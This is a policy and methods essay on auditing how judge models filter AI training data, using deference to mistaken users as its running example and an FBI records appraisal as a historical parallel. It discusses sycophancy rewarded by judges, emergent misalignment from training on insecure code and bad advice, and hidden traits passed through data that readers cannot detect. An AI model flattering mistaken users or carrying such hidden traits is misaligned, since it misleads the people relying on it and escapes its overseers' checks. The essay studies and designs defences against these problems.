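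Jo and Gebru object that a model trained on such data reflects the kind of people who use Reddit. Deference raises a worse problem because users enjoy being deferred to. A mistaken user who hears that they're right has no sign that anything went wrong and may well rate the answer highly, especially if their preferences have drifted toward what the model shows them.

Users can be better judges of rules than of individual answers. Someone may enjoy a flattering reply and still not want developers to train models on flattery. A developer who wants to rely on users could therefore ask them what the rule should favour, and give less weight to how users rate answers about them.

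### Asking the public about a standard

OpenAI has tried something like this with its Model Spec, a published standard for how its models should behave. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller attempt. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. The researchers chose prompts where people could reasonably disagree about the best answer.

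The participants ranked answers rather than commenting on the Model Spec directly. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50%. Agreement was high on honesty and on expressing uncertainty, and disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

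For the deferential rule, this design has an advantage over ratings. The participants read prompts that the researchers had chosen, so they had less reason to enjoy flattery meant for someone else. But a participant who shared a user's mistake might still prefer the answer that agreed with it.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. A reasoning model suggested new wording and kept whatever brought the rankings closer to people's, and a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The automated method missed that participants would want a model to pick up indirect hints of suicidal intent, but the researcher recognised this. OpenAI's internal review then adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside. Proposals to change the Spec's highest-level rules were less likely to succeed. The team didn't check the final proposals with the participants,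 and lists legitimacy among its concerns.

The public therefore influenced the wording of the standard, but OpenAI kept authority over it. American law required the National Archives to answer significant comments, and a court could check whether it had. The participants in OpenAI's study had no comparable right. The study also covered only the text of the Spec. Finding out whether the new wording changed how any model behaved would require a separate test.

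### A model that applies a written standard

The ranker in OpenAI's study is an example of the last option, and Anthropic already has Claude rank responses against its constitution. Only a model can apply a standard to millions of candidates. OpenAI could ask its staff what the Spec was intended to mean, but they couldn't have checked hundreds of thousands of rankings. If a developer publishes the standard, anyone can read and criticise it.

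The text always leaves some room for interpretation, however. For example, OpenAI says that an instruction to fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum could lead to quite different rankings. Its ranker had previously learned from human preference data, and the company expects that this influenced how the ranker applied the Spec. If the people who supplied those data liked deference, the ranker could rate agreeable answers as more helpful, and reading the Spec would not reveal this bias.

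A developer can test a model for bias more easily than it could test a committee. It can have the model score the same answers under different wording, or give the same standard to models from several developers and compare the results. These tests should reveal a bias specific to one model, but not one that all the models share. Having a model apply the standard also doesn't settle who should write it.

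### When the rule changes every week

ICE's records schedule took more than four years to go from proposal to approval. A retention rule that changes weekly would go through over 200 versions in that time, and six during a 45-day comment period alone. The number of outputs is less of a problem, because a records schedule sets the treatment of a whole class of records and staff can then apply it to any quantity. Retention rules could work the same way if outsiders approved the principles and left the developer free to change the details.

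Some existing arrangements resemble this, such as the division of work at the Hoover Archives. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a mix of background values and explicit rules, with a process for changing individual parts.

A choice that looks technical can decide a question of principle. Desai and colleagues give the example of "quality" filters for web text, which often score pages by how closely they resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia. Researchers have found that such filters select against writing by people from "poorer, less educated, rural areas". Developers probably wouldn't have proposed that as a principle. The deferential rule's stated principle is fine too, and the problem is entirely in how the judge applies it.

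The principles should therefore include limits on a rule's effects. For example, an outside body could require that, when users are mistaken, deferential answers be kept no more than 1.05 times as often as other answers. The developer could rewrite the judge's instructions every week and would need permission only to exceed the limit. If every round reached the limit, ten rounds would raise the share of deferential answers from 10% to about 15%, compared with 86.5% under the original rule. The limit must apply only when users are mistaken, because a sound test of correctness will keep more answers that agree with people who are right.

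Such limits protect only against traits that somebody has thought to list. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that curators deal with a similar problem by setting dates for reappraisal. The outside body could review its list at fixed dates and whenever the developer changes generators, and accept comments at any time.

This arrangement would draw on the strengths of most of the six answers. The developer would write the rule, a judge model would apply it, and a professional reviewer would check it against the limits. Users and affected groups would help choose the limits, and the law would require the developer to publish them and answer objections. This would be more expensive than leaving everything to the developer, so it makes sense only for traits that could do real harm.

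### Several rules, and who sets their weights

A developer could also avoid choosing one authority by letting judges with different loyalties take turns. The earlier results on loops with two judges suggest that taking turns protects minority tastes better than averaging the judges' scores.

It also makes each judge's share of the turns very important. Suppose a judge trained on users' ratings keeps 60% of deferential answers and 40% of the rest, while a judge trained on a patients' panel does the reverse. If they take equal turns, half of each kind survives, and deference stays at its starting level of 10%. If the users' judge takes 70% of the turns, the rule keeps 54% of deferential answers and 46% of others. After ten rounds without reference data, about 36% of answers would defer.

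No formula for the weights is neutral. The effect of equal weights depends on how people are grouped, because a group that splits in two doubles its influence. Weights based on population would leave the patients with very little influence. If the groups paid for their own judges, the richest might end up with the most say. Library consortia, in which institutions share purchases and collections, have had this trouble, and Jo and Gebru note that differences in what members can afford to contribute may produce unequal power. Vetoes, like those that Hatgis-Kessell's team simulated, would avoid weights, but somebody would have to decide who holds one.

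OpenAI also raises the possibility of offering several default behaviours that reflect different perspectives. Users could then choose between them, and nobody would have to combine every view in one model. This would suit matters of taste, such as how warm or blunt a model should be. It would be less help to the person with the medicine, who might choose the most agreeable version. Limiting how far any default can defer to mistaken users would cover the dangerous cases and let users choose the rest.

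The body that sets the limits should probably set the weights too, since both determine whose interests prevail. Weights are at least easy to publish. If a patients' group learned that its judge had 30% of the turns, it could argue for half of them without reading any of the judges' instructions.

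## How could the effects of a retention rule be audited?

A published limit on how often a retention rule keeps deferential answers is of little use unless someone can check whether the developer met it. The kept data is the easiest to inspect, but it isn't enough on its own.

In the invented example, the rule kept 60 of 100 deferential candidates and 360 of 900 others, so 14.3% of the kept answers deferred. An auditor who sees only the kept answers can't tell whether the rule favoured deference, ignored it or worked against it. The figure would be the same if the generator had deferred 14.3% of the time and the rule had ignored deference. It would also be the same if the generator had deferred 20% of the time and the rule had kept 40% of deferential answers and 60% of the rest.

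In *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts*, Singh, Bhatia and Joshi (2026) faced a similar limit when they tested whether models that match images with text rate art by men above art by women. They found no significant difference, but they could compare only works whose makers' gender they could infer from museum records. That left out 618 of 1,500 works, many of them textiles and ceramics, where women's work is especially likely to be unsigned.

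With a record of all 1,000 candidates, the auditor can compare the survival rates directly. They are 60% and 40%, a gap of 0.20. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/900) = 0.052

so the gap is about 3.9 standard errors. A rule that treated both kinds of answer alike would produce a gap this large only about once in 10,000 audits.

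### A random log of candidates

The developer can audit a rule without storing every candidate by drawing a random sample before the rule runs, then recording whether the rule keeps each sampled candidate and why. The precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total, so a sample of 1,000 would be enough whether the generator wrote fifty thousand candidates or fifty million. If the developer already stores every candidate the rule keeps, it needs only a random sample of the rejected ones and the total numbers kept and rejected.

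Auditors can use a log of this kind to measure the rule's whole effect on a trait, whatever causes that effect. They can also investigate questions that nobody had thought of when the developer made the log. If users complain next year that a model has become preachy, an auditor can count the preachy answers among those kept and those rejected.

Detecting small effects, however, requires many labelled candidates. Suppose a rule retains 42% of deferential answers and 40% of others, a ratio exactly at the suggested limit of 1.05. If 10% of candidates defer, the auditor needs about 27,000 labelled candidates for that gap to reach two standard errors. Labelling them by hand would take 450 hours at a minute each.

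Most auditors would therefore use a model to label the log, and its mistakes would usually shrink the measured gap. If the labelling model catches 90% of deferential answers in the example and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the measured survival rates become 53% and 40%. The problem is worse if the same model is also the judge. If it can't detect a subtle kind of flattery, it may keep flattering answers and also fail to label them, so the log would show no sign of the flattery. People should check a sample of the labels, and the labelling model should come from a different family than the judge.

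### Paired tests

An auditor can also give the rule two cases that differ in one trait and see whether it treats them differently. The neatest way to test for deference is to change the prompt and keep the answer the same. For example, the auditor could pair an answer that argues for charging drivers to enter a city centre with two prompts, one from a user who supports the charge and one from a user who opposes it. The two cases then differ only in whether the answer agrees with the user.

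Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 such pairs. The rule makes the same decision about both versions in 900 of them, keeps only the agreeing version in 60, and keeps only the disagreeing version in 40. The difference of 20 is two standard errors, since the standard error is the square root of the 100 pairs in which the rule kept only one version. So with 1,000 pairs the auditor can detect the same gap of two percentage points that took 27,000 logged candidates to detect.

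Questions of fact need a different design, because a good rule should reject an answer that repeats a user's mistake. The auditor can submit the same wrong answer about a medicine to the rule twice, once as a reply to a user who has stated the mistaken belief and once as a reply to a user who has only asked. If the rule accepts the error more readily when the user believes it, the judge is rewarding deference.

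Paired tests take little effort, and an outsider could run them without reading the judge's instructions. But they can miss an effect that comes through a trait that accompanies the one being tested. If deferential answers survive more often only because they tend to be longer, pairs with otherwise identical text will show no gap, even though deference still spreads. An auditor who finds a gap in the log but none in the pairs should look for something that usually accompanies deference. OpenAI's audit of creature words, which compared outputs for the same task with and without them, was a looser version of a paired test.

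### Retraining under another rule

An auditor has to train models to measure what the next model will learn, because this can't be measured from a log or a set of pairs, and some traits pass through text in which no reader can see them. The auditor trains one copy of a model on the kept answers and another on an equal number chosen at random from the same candidates. If the copies differ consistently, the rule caused the difference, even if nobody can find it in the text. The random set will also contain more wrong answers, so a developer choosing between two versions of a rule should train a copy on the answers each version keeps.

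One run of each isn't enough, because results can vary as widely as they did across Dang's three runs. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained twelve copies for every filter they tested, combining four random starting points with three orderings of the data. Few developers would train that many full-sized models, so in practice the audit would use small ones.

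### Do small models predict large ones?

Small models mostly predict how the choice of training data will affect a larger model's general skill at predicting text. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten datasets. The datasets ranked in much the same order with 57-million-parameter models as with 760-million-parameter models, though the smaller models used 175 times less computing. This could hold even on tests where the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing. With 370 times less computing, the agreement weakened on two of six tests.

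The ranking can also depend on how the small models are trained. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could reverse which of two datasets looked better. Large steps introduce curvature effects that differ between datasets. With a tiny learning rate, a small model's ranking of 23 ways of preparing data correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from a carefully tuned one-billion-parameter model.

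Both studies measured prediction error, which isn't what a developer auditing for deference cares about. The closest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two became misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others, the smallest with 30 billion, became misaligned in one run. An audit on a model with a few billion parameters would probably have found no misalignment.

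Yet in Paulo's experiments every model became misaligned after training on bad advice, including models with about one billion parameters. Bad advice is closer to the harmful answers that the tests detect, which may be why small models generalise from it more easily. Whether a small model can stand in for a larger one seems to depend on the trait and the data, so auditors can't assume that a reassuring result for one rule holds for another.

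Wang's remedy, a tiny learning rate, could make this worse. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared late, after models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. With GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and preserved nearly all the task performance. A tiny learning rate might rank datasets reliably but hide the trait the auditor is looking for. It would be safer to train the small models for as long as the real one, at ordinary learning rates and in at least two sizes. If the effect grows with size, the developer has a reason to pay for a larger test.

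### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Data attribution works backwards from a model's behaviour to the examples that encouraged it. The standard estimate of an example's influence is

−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

where ∇φ is the direction in which a change of weights most increases the behaviour, and ∇ℓ is the direction that most increases the model's error on the example. The matrix H describes how the error curves as the weights change. Training reduces error, which explains the minus sign. An example therefore gets a high score if learning from it pushes the weights towards the behaviour. A cheaper version leaves out H and measures the angle between the two directions.

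Paulo's team trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Models trained on only the top-scoring tenth gave misaligned answers at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than models trained on a random tenth, and the rate for models trained on the bottom tenth was about 20 points lower.

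The examples that look most harmful to a reader only partly overlap with those that most change a model's behaviour. In a dataset of half good and half bad advice, a safety classifier called WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and better than influence scores did. But filtering by influence scores changed the trained model's behaviour more than filtering with WildGuard.

These results make attribution more useful for diagnosing misalignment than for fixing it. A random 5% of the bad advice produced about as much misalignment as the full set, so the examples must largely duplicate one another's effect, and deleting the most harmful ones leaves many others that have a similar effect. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes tracing sycophancy in a similar way and checking the results by retraining. It also reports that examples in the same category differed in how much they contributed.

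Scoring the data takes roughly one extra pass through it, and confirming the scores requires retraining. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) warns that existing methods scale poorly to modern models, and proposes one that can trace a behaviour to particular phrases. Using another model's scores saves money but is less accurate. Paulo and colleagues found that scores worked best on the model that produced them. In Khaddaj's tests on image classifiers, scores from models a thousand times smaller did nearly as well as the large model's own, but even those correlated at only about 0.21 with the results of retraining.

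Attribution usually covers only the examples a model trained on, so it can't show what a rule removed. A log would let an auditor calculate influence scores for rejected candidates as well. If high-scoring candidates survived more often than low-scoring ones, the covariance formula, with influence as the trait, would estimate how far the rule shifted the behaviour. This would work even for a trait that no reader could see. Paulo's team didn't try it, and the estimate would probably be rough, given the weak correlations.

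### Testing the generator

An auditor also needs to know how the generator behaves before any selection. In the earlier example, selection raised deference from 10% to 14.3% in the kept data, but the new model imitated that data imperfectly and deferred only 12% of the time. Someone who tested only the new model would see a rise of two percentage points and might conclude that the rule had little effect, but a later model that imitated its data more closely would show a larger rise.

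These tests require few resources, but the auditor has to use the same prompts and the same measure at each stage. The tests should include the system prompts used in training, since the student model that expressed a love of wolves when its system prompt called it ChatGPT rarely mentioned them otherwise. The bigger weakness is that auditors can test only for traits they have thought of.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

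*Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, which appeared in October 2026, describes a way to avoid that weakness. In its method, STIFLE, one generator writes several datasets for unrelated tasks, such as number lists, code and summaries. The auditor fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset and records how its weights change. Because the tasks require different skills, the part of the change that reflects skill should vary a lot, while a trait that the generator passes on with everything it writes should contribute about the same amount each time.

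STIFLE therefore looks for the direction in which the changes agree most. It calculates S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S is the matrix of the changes' variances and covariances. In an invented case with two independent directions, the average change is 5 along a skill and 1 along a trait, so the average mostly reflects the skill. If the variances are 4 and 0.01, dividing each average by its variance gives 1.25 for the skill and 100 for the trait.

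The auditor still has to find out what the direction means. The researchers made large changes to a model's weights along it and asked the model ordinary questions, such as the capital of France. Over a range of strengths, the model began to mention the animal its teacher loved, and beyond that range it wrote nonsense. A much smaller adjustment removed the preference without harming its performance on the task.

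This is the only method here that can reveal a hidden trait without someone guessing it first, and it takes about ten short training runs. But the evidence is narrow. The team tested one model with 7 billion parameters, and every trait was a love of some animal, planted with the same instruction each time. The calculation always returns some direction, which might be only a harmless formatting habit. It also relies on the generator and the student sharing a base model, so it would be less useful for data from another company.

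The paper argues that a trait which transfers unevenly is less of a threat because students won't reliably acquire it. That seems too reassuring, since a model that deferred to users only about medicines could do serious harm, and STIFLE might well miss it. The method also can't distinguish between a trait that came from the generator and one that the same retention rule favoured in every dataset. An auditor could run it twice, once on kept answers and once on random candidates, but nobody has yet tested this.

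### The FBI files

American archivists carried out a large audit of this general kind in 1981, after the lawsuit over the FBI's destruction of files. The trial judge's findings, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *American Friends Service Committee, et al. v. William H. Webster* (1983), show why it was needed. For more than thirty years, nobody at the National Archives had looked at any FBI files. In 1978 its staff inspected 76, all chosen by FBI personnel. The FBI's requests to destroy field office files in 1975 and 1976 were no longer than about 150 words.

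In January 1980 the judge, Harold Greene, ordered the FBI to stop destroying files until the court had approved a new plan. The American Historical Association (1980) told its members that the plan had to be based on inspection "by trained archivists and historians". More than a year later almost nothing had happened, so Greene set deadlines.

The FBI had about 25 million case files in 214 categories. The National Archives' *Appraisal of the Records of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1981) describes how a team of seventeen examined 17,580 files at headquarters, seven field offices and two offices abroad. The team chose a random starting point in each category and took files at regular intervals. It took extra files from small categories, where a proportional sample might have contained only one. An archivist recorded each file's size, dates, subject, investigative methods and research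 value on a sheet.

The team also guarded against tampering. A computer produced the lists of files, and the FBI saw each list only on the morning when the archivists came for the files. Archivists went into the file rooms with FBI staff. A fixed rule determined which neighbouring file replaced a missing one, so nobody could choose a convenient substitute. Files kept overnight went into cabinets to which only the archivists had keys.

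About 73% of the files in the main sample had no research value, and the archivists rated only 149 as having high value. Some 37.3% of security files were useful, compared with 23.5% of criminal files. The National Archives could use these figures to justify discarding most of the collection, and the plan kept about a sixth of it by volume. The team knew that a sample would miss rare cases, so it also asked scholars to nominate important ones and drew up a list of several thousand to keep.

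According to a table in the report, archivists who find nothing of interest in 35 random files can be 95% confident that less than 10% of the category is interesting. (The accompanying text wrongly says this holds even if one file is interesting, but the limit would then be about 13%.) Similarly, an AI developer who found no example of a trait in 1,000 random rejected outputs could be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of all rejected outputs have it.

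The study team had to discard its sample for the Washington field office because so many of the files had already been destroyed. To test the FBI's claim that field office files added little, the team also wanted to compare 968 headquarters files with their field office counterparts, but it could find fewer than 200 of the counterparts. Most of those pairs received the same rating, and where the ratings differed, the headquarters file usually scored higher. This gives the FBI's claim some support, but the surviving files may differ from the destroyed ones. A developer can avoid this problem by drawing its sample before the rule discards anything.

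The National Archives later called the audit the most expensive appraisal in its history. Much of the cost came from doing thirty years of checking at once, on paper records. Greene did not accept the final schedule until September 1986. *The FBI Records Appraisal* (Bradsher, 1988) calls the audit perhaps the most important appraisal that federal archivists had carried out.

### A minimum audit record

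A developer could do most of this work in advance by keeping a small record each time it applies a rule.

| What to keep | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the rule, including the judge model, its instructions, thresholds and dates | Connect a change in the data with a change in the rule |
| The generator's exact version, settings and instructions, including any removed before training | Test the generator and produce new candidates |
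| Numbers of candidates and survivors for each kind of prompt | Find out whether the rule changed the mix of questions |
| At least 1,000 random candidates for each main kind of prompt, drawn before the rule runs, with scores, decisions and reasons | Compare survival rates for any trait, including one nobody has listed yet |
| Paired tests for the traits that matter most | Separate a judge's taste for a trait from its taste for a companion such as length |
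| The same trait tests on the generator, the kept data and the new model | Separate the effect of selection from the effect of learning |
| A labelled placeholder for anything withheld | See how much is missing and why |

A sample of 1,000 is a compromise. It would easily detect the deferential rule but not a small breach of the 1.05 limit, which the paired tests are better suited to detect. If the rule changes only slightly from week to week, an auditor can combine several weeks' samples. Retraining is too expensive to require every time, so it makes sense to save it for a new generator, a major rule change or cases where the cheaper tests suggest a problem.

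The public should see what each rule is for, the counts, and the survival rates for traits that could do harm. An outside auditor should see the whole record and choose the random sample, since a developer that chose it could repeat what the FBI did in 1978. Patients' groups and others affected by the answers could submit their own pairs and see which ones the rule kept.

It also matters whose needs the record is meant to serve. The appeals court found that the FBI considered only its own needs in its 1975 and 1976 plans. *Appraisal and the FBI Files Case* (1986) used the dispute to question the habit of putting a government's needs for evidence before the public's need for information. Engineers who design a log only to fix bugs could make the same mistake if they record that an answer broke the format but nothing about what it told the user.

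Existing disclosure laws don't require such a record, and the FBI case suggests what a legal duty should include. The appeals court held that the law didn't oblige archivists to inspect files before approving their destruction, although Greene could order an inspection as a remedy. It did require reasons for destroying them. If lawmakers wanted regular inspection under a law on retention rules, they would have to require it explicitly.

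### Privacy and dangerous content

Most rejected outputs contain no private facts about anyone, but the prompts may come from real conversations. The FBI and the archivists faced a harder version of this privacy problem. FBI staff covered informants' names with small pieces of tape, but not the information the informants had supplied. They put envelopes over grand jury testimony, tax information and some wiretap material, and labeled each one with the kind of record it covered. The archivists could still judge most of the file and see how much they were missing.

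A developer could mask names and addresses in the same way. The details of an illness or a quarrel can still identify someone, so the full log should stay with the auditors. If a user asks the developer to delete a conversation, the developer can erase the text but keep the rule's decision and the trait labels. Removing the whole entry could distort the sample, since people who ask for deletion may tend to discuss particular subjects. The log also needs an end date, perhaps when the last model trained on the data goes out of use.

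Rejected answers may include working malware or instructions for making a weapon, and anyone who stole a log of them could train another model on them. For these answers, a developer could keep only the category, score and decision in the main log. But an auditor who can't read any of the answers can't tell whether the rule is also rejecting ordinary chemistry homework. Keeping the full text of a small sample, encrypted and open only to specially cleared auditors, would allow that check at much less risk than keeping everything.

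### Trade secrets, lawsuits and cost

Developers can reasonably object to publishing a judge's full instructions, because competitors could copy them. They have much less reason to withhold survival rates, because a competitor learns little from knowing that deferential answers survived 1.5 times as often as others. Auditors can read the instructions on the developer's premises, and paired tests don't require anyone outside to read them.

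The exceptions need careful drafting. The appeals court ruled that archivists could inspect tax, grand jury and electronic surveillance records in the FBI's files only if the bureau's director or the President approved. A law that let developers decide for themselves what counted as a trade secret would give them a similar veto. Naming the protected categories in advance and having someone independent settle disputes would be better.

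Some developers may worry more that a log could be used against them in court. Greene thought the FBI's 1977 plan was biased towards destroying records because the FBI wanted to avoid freedom of information requests. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that officials are bound to consider the administrative burden of a major law and that doing so doesn't prove a bad motive. An outsider would find it just as hard to tell whether a developer deleted its logs to save trouble or to hide something. A fixed minimum period for keeping logs would make it unnecessary to judge the developer's motive.

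Storage is the weakest objection to keeping a log of sampled candidates. A long answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes. If a developer sampled 1,000 candidates a week for each of ten kinds of prompt, a year's log would come to about 21 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Labelling the samples and paying independent auditors would cost far more, and those costs would burden small developers most. A university group that releases a model for research could reasonably keep the log and label the samples only when someone has a reason to examine them.
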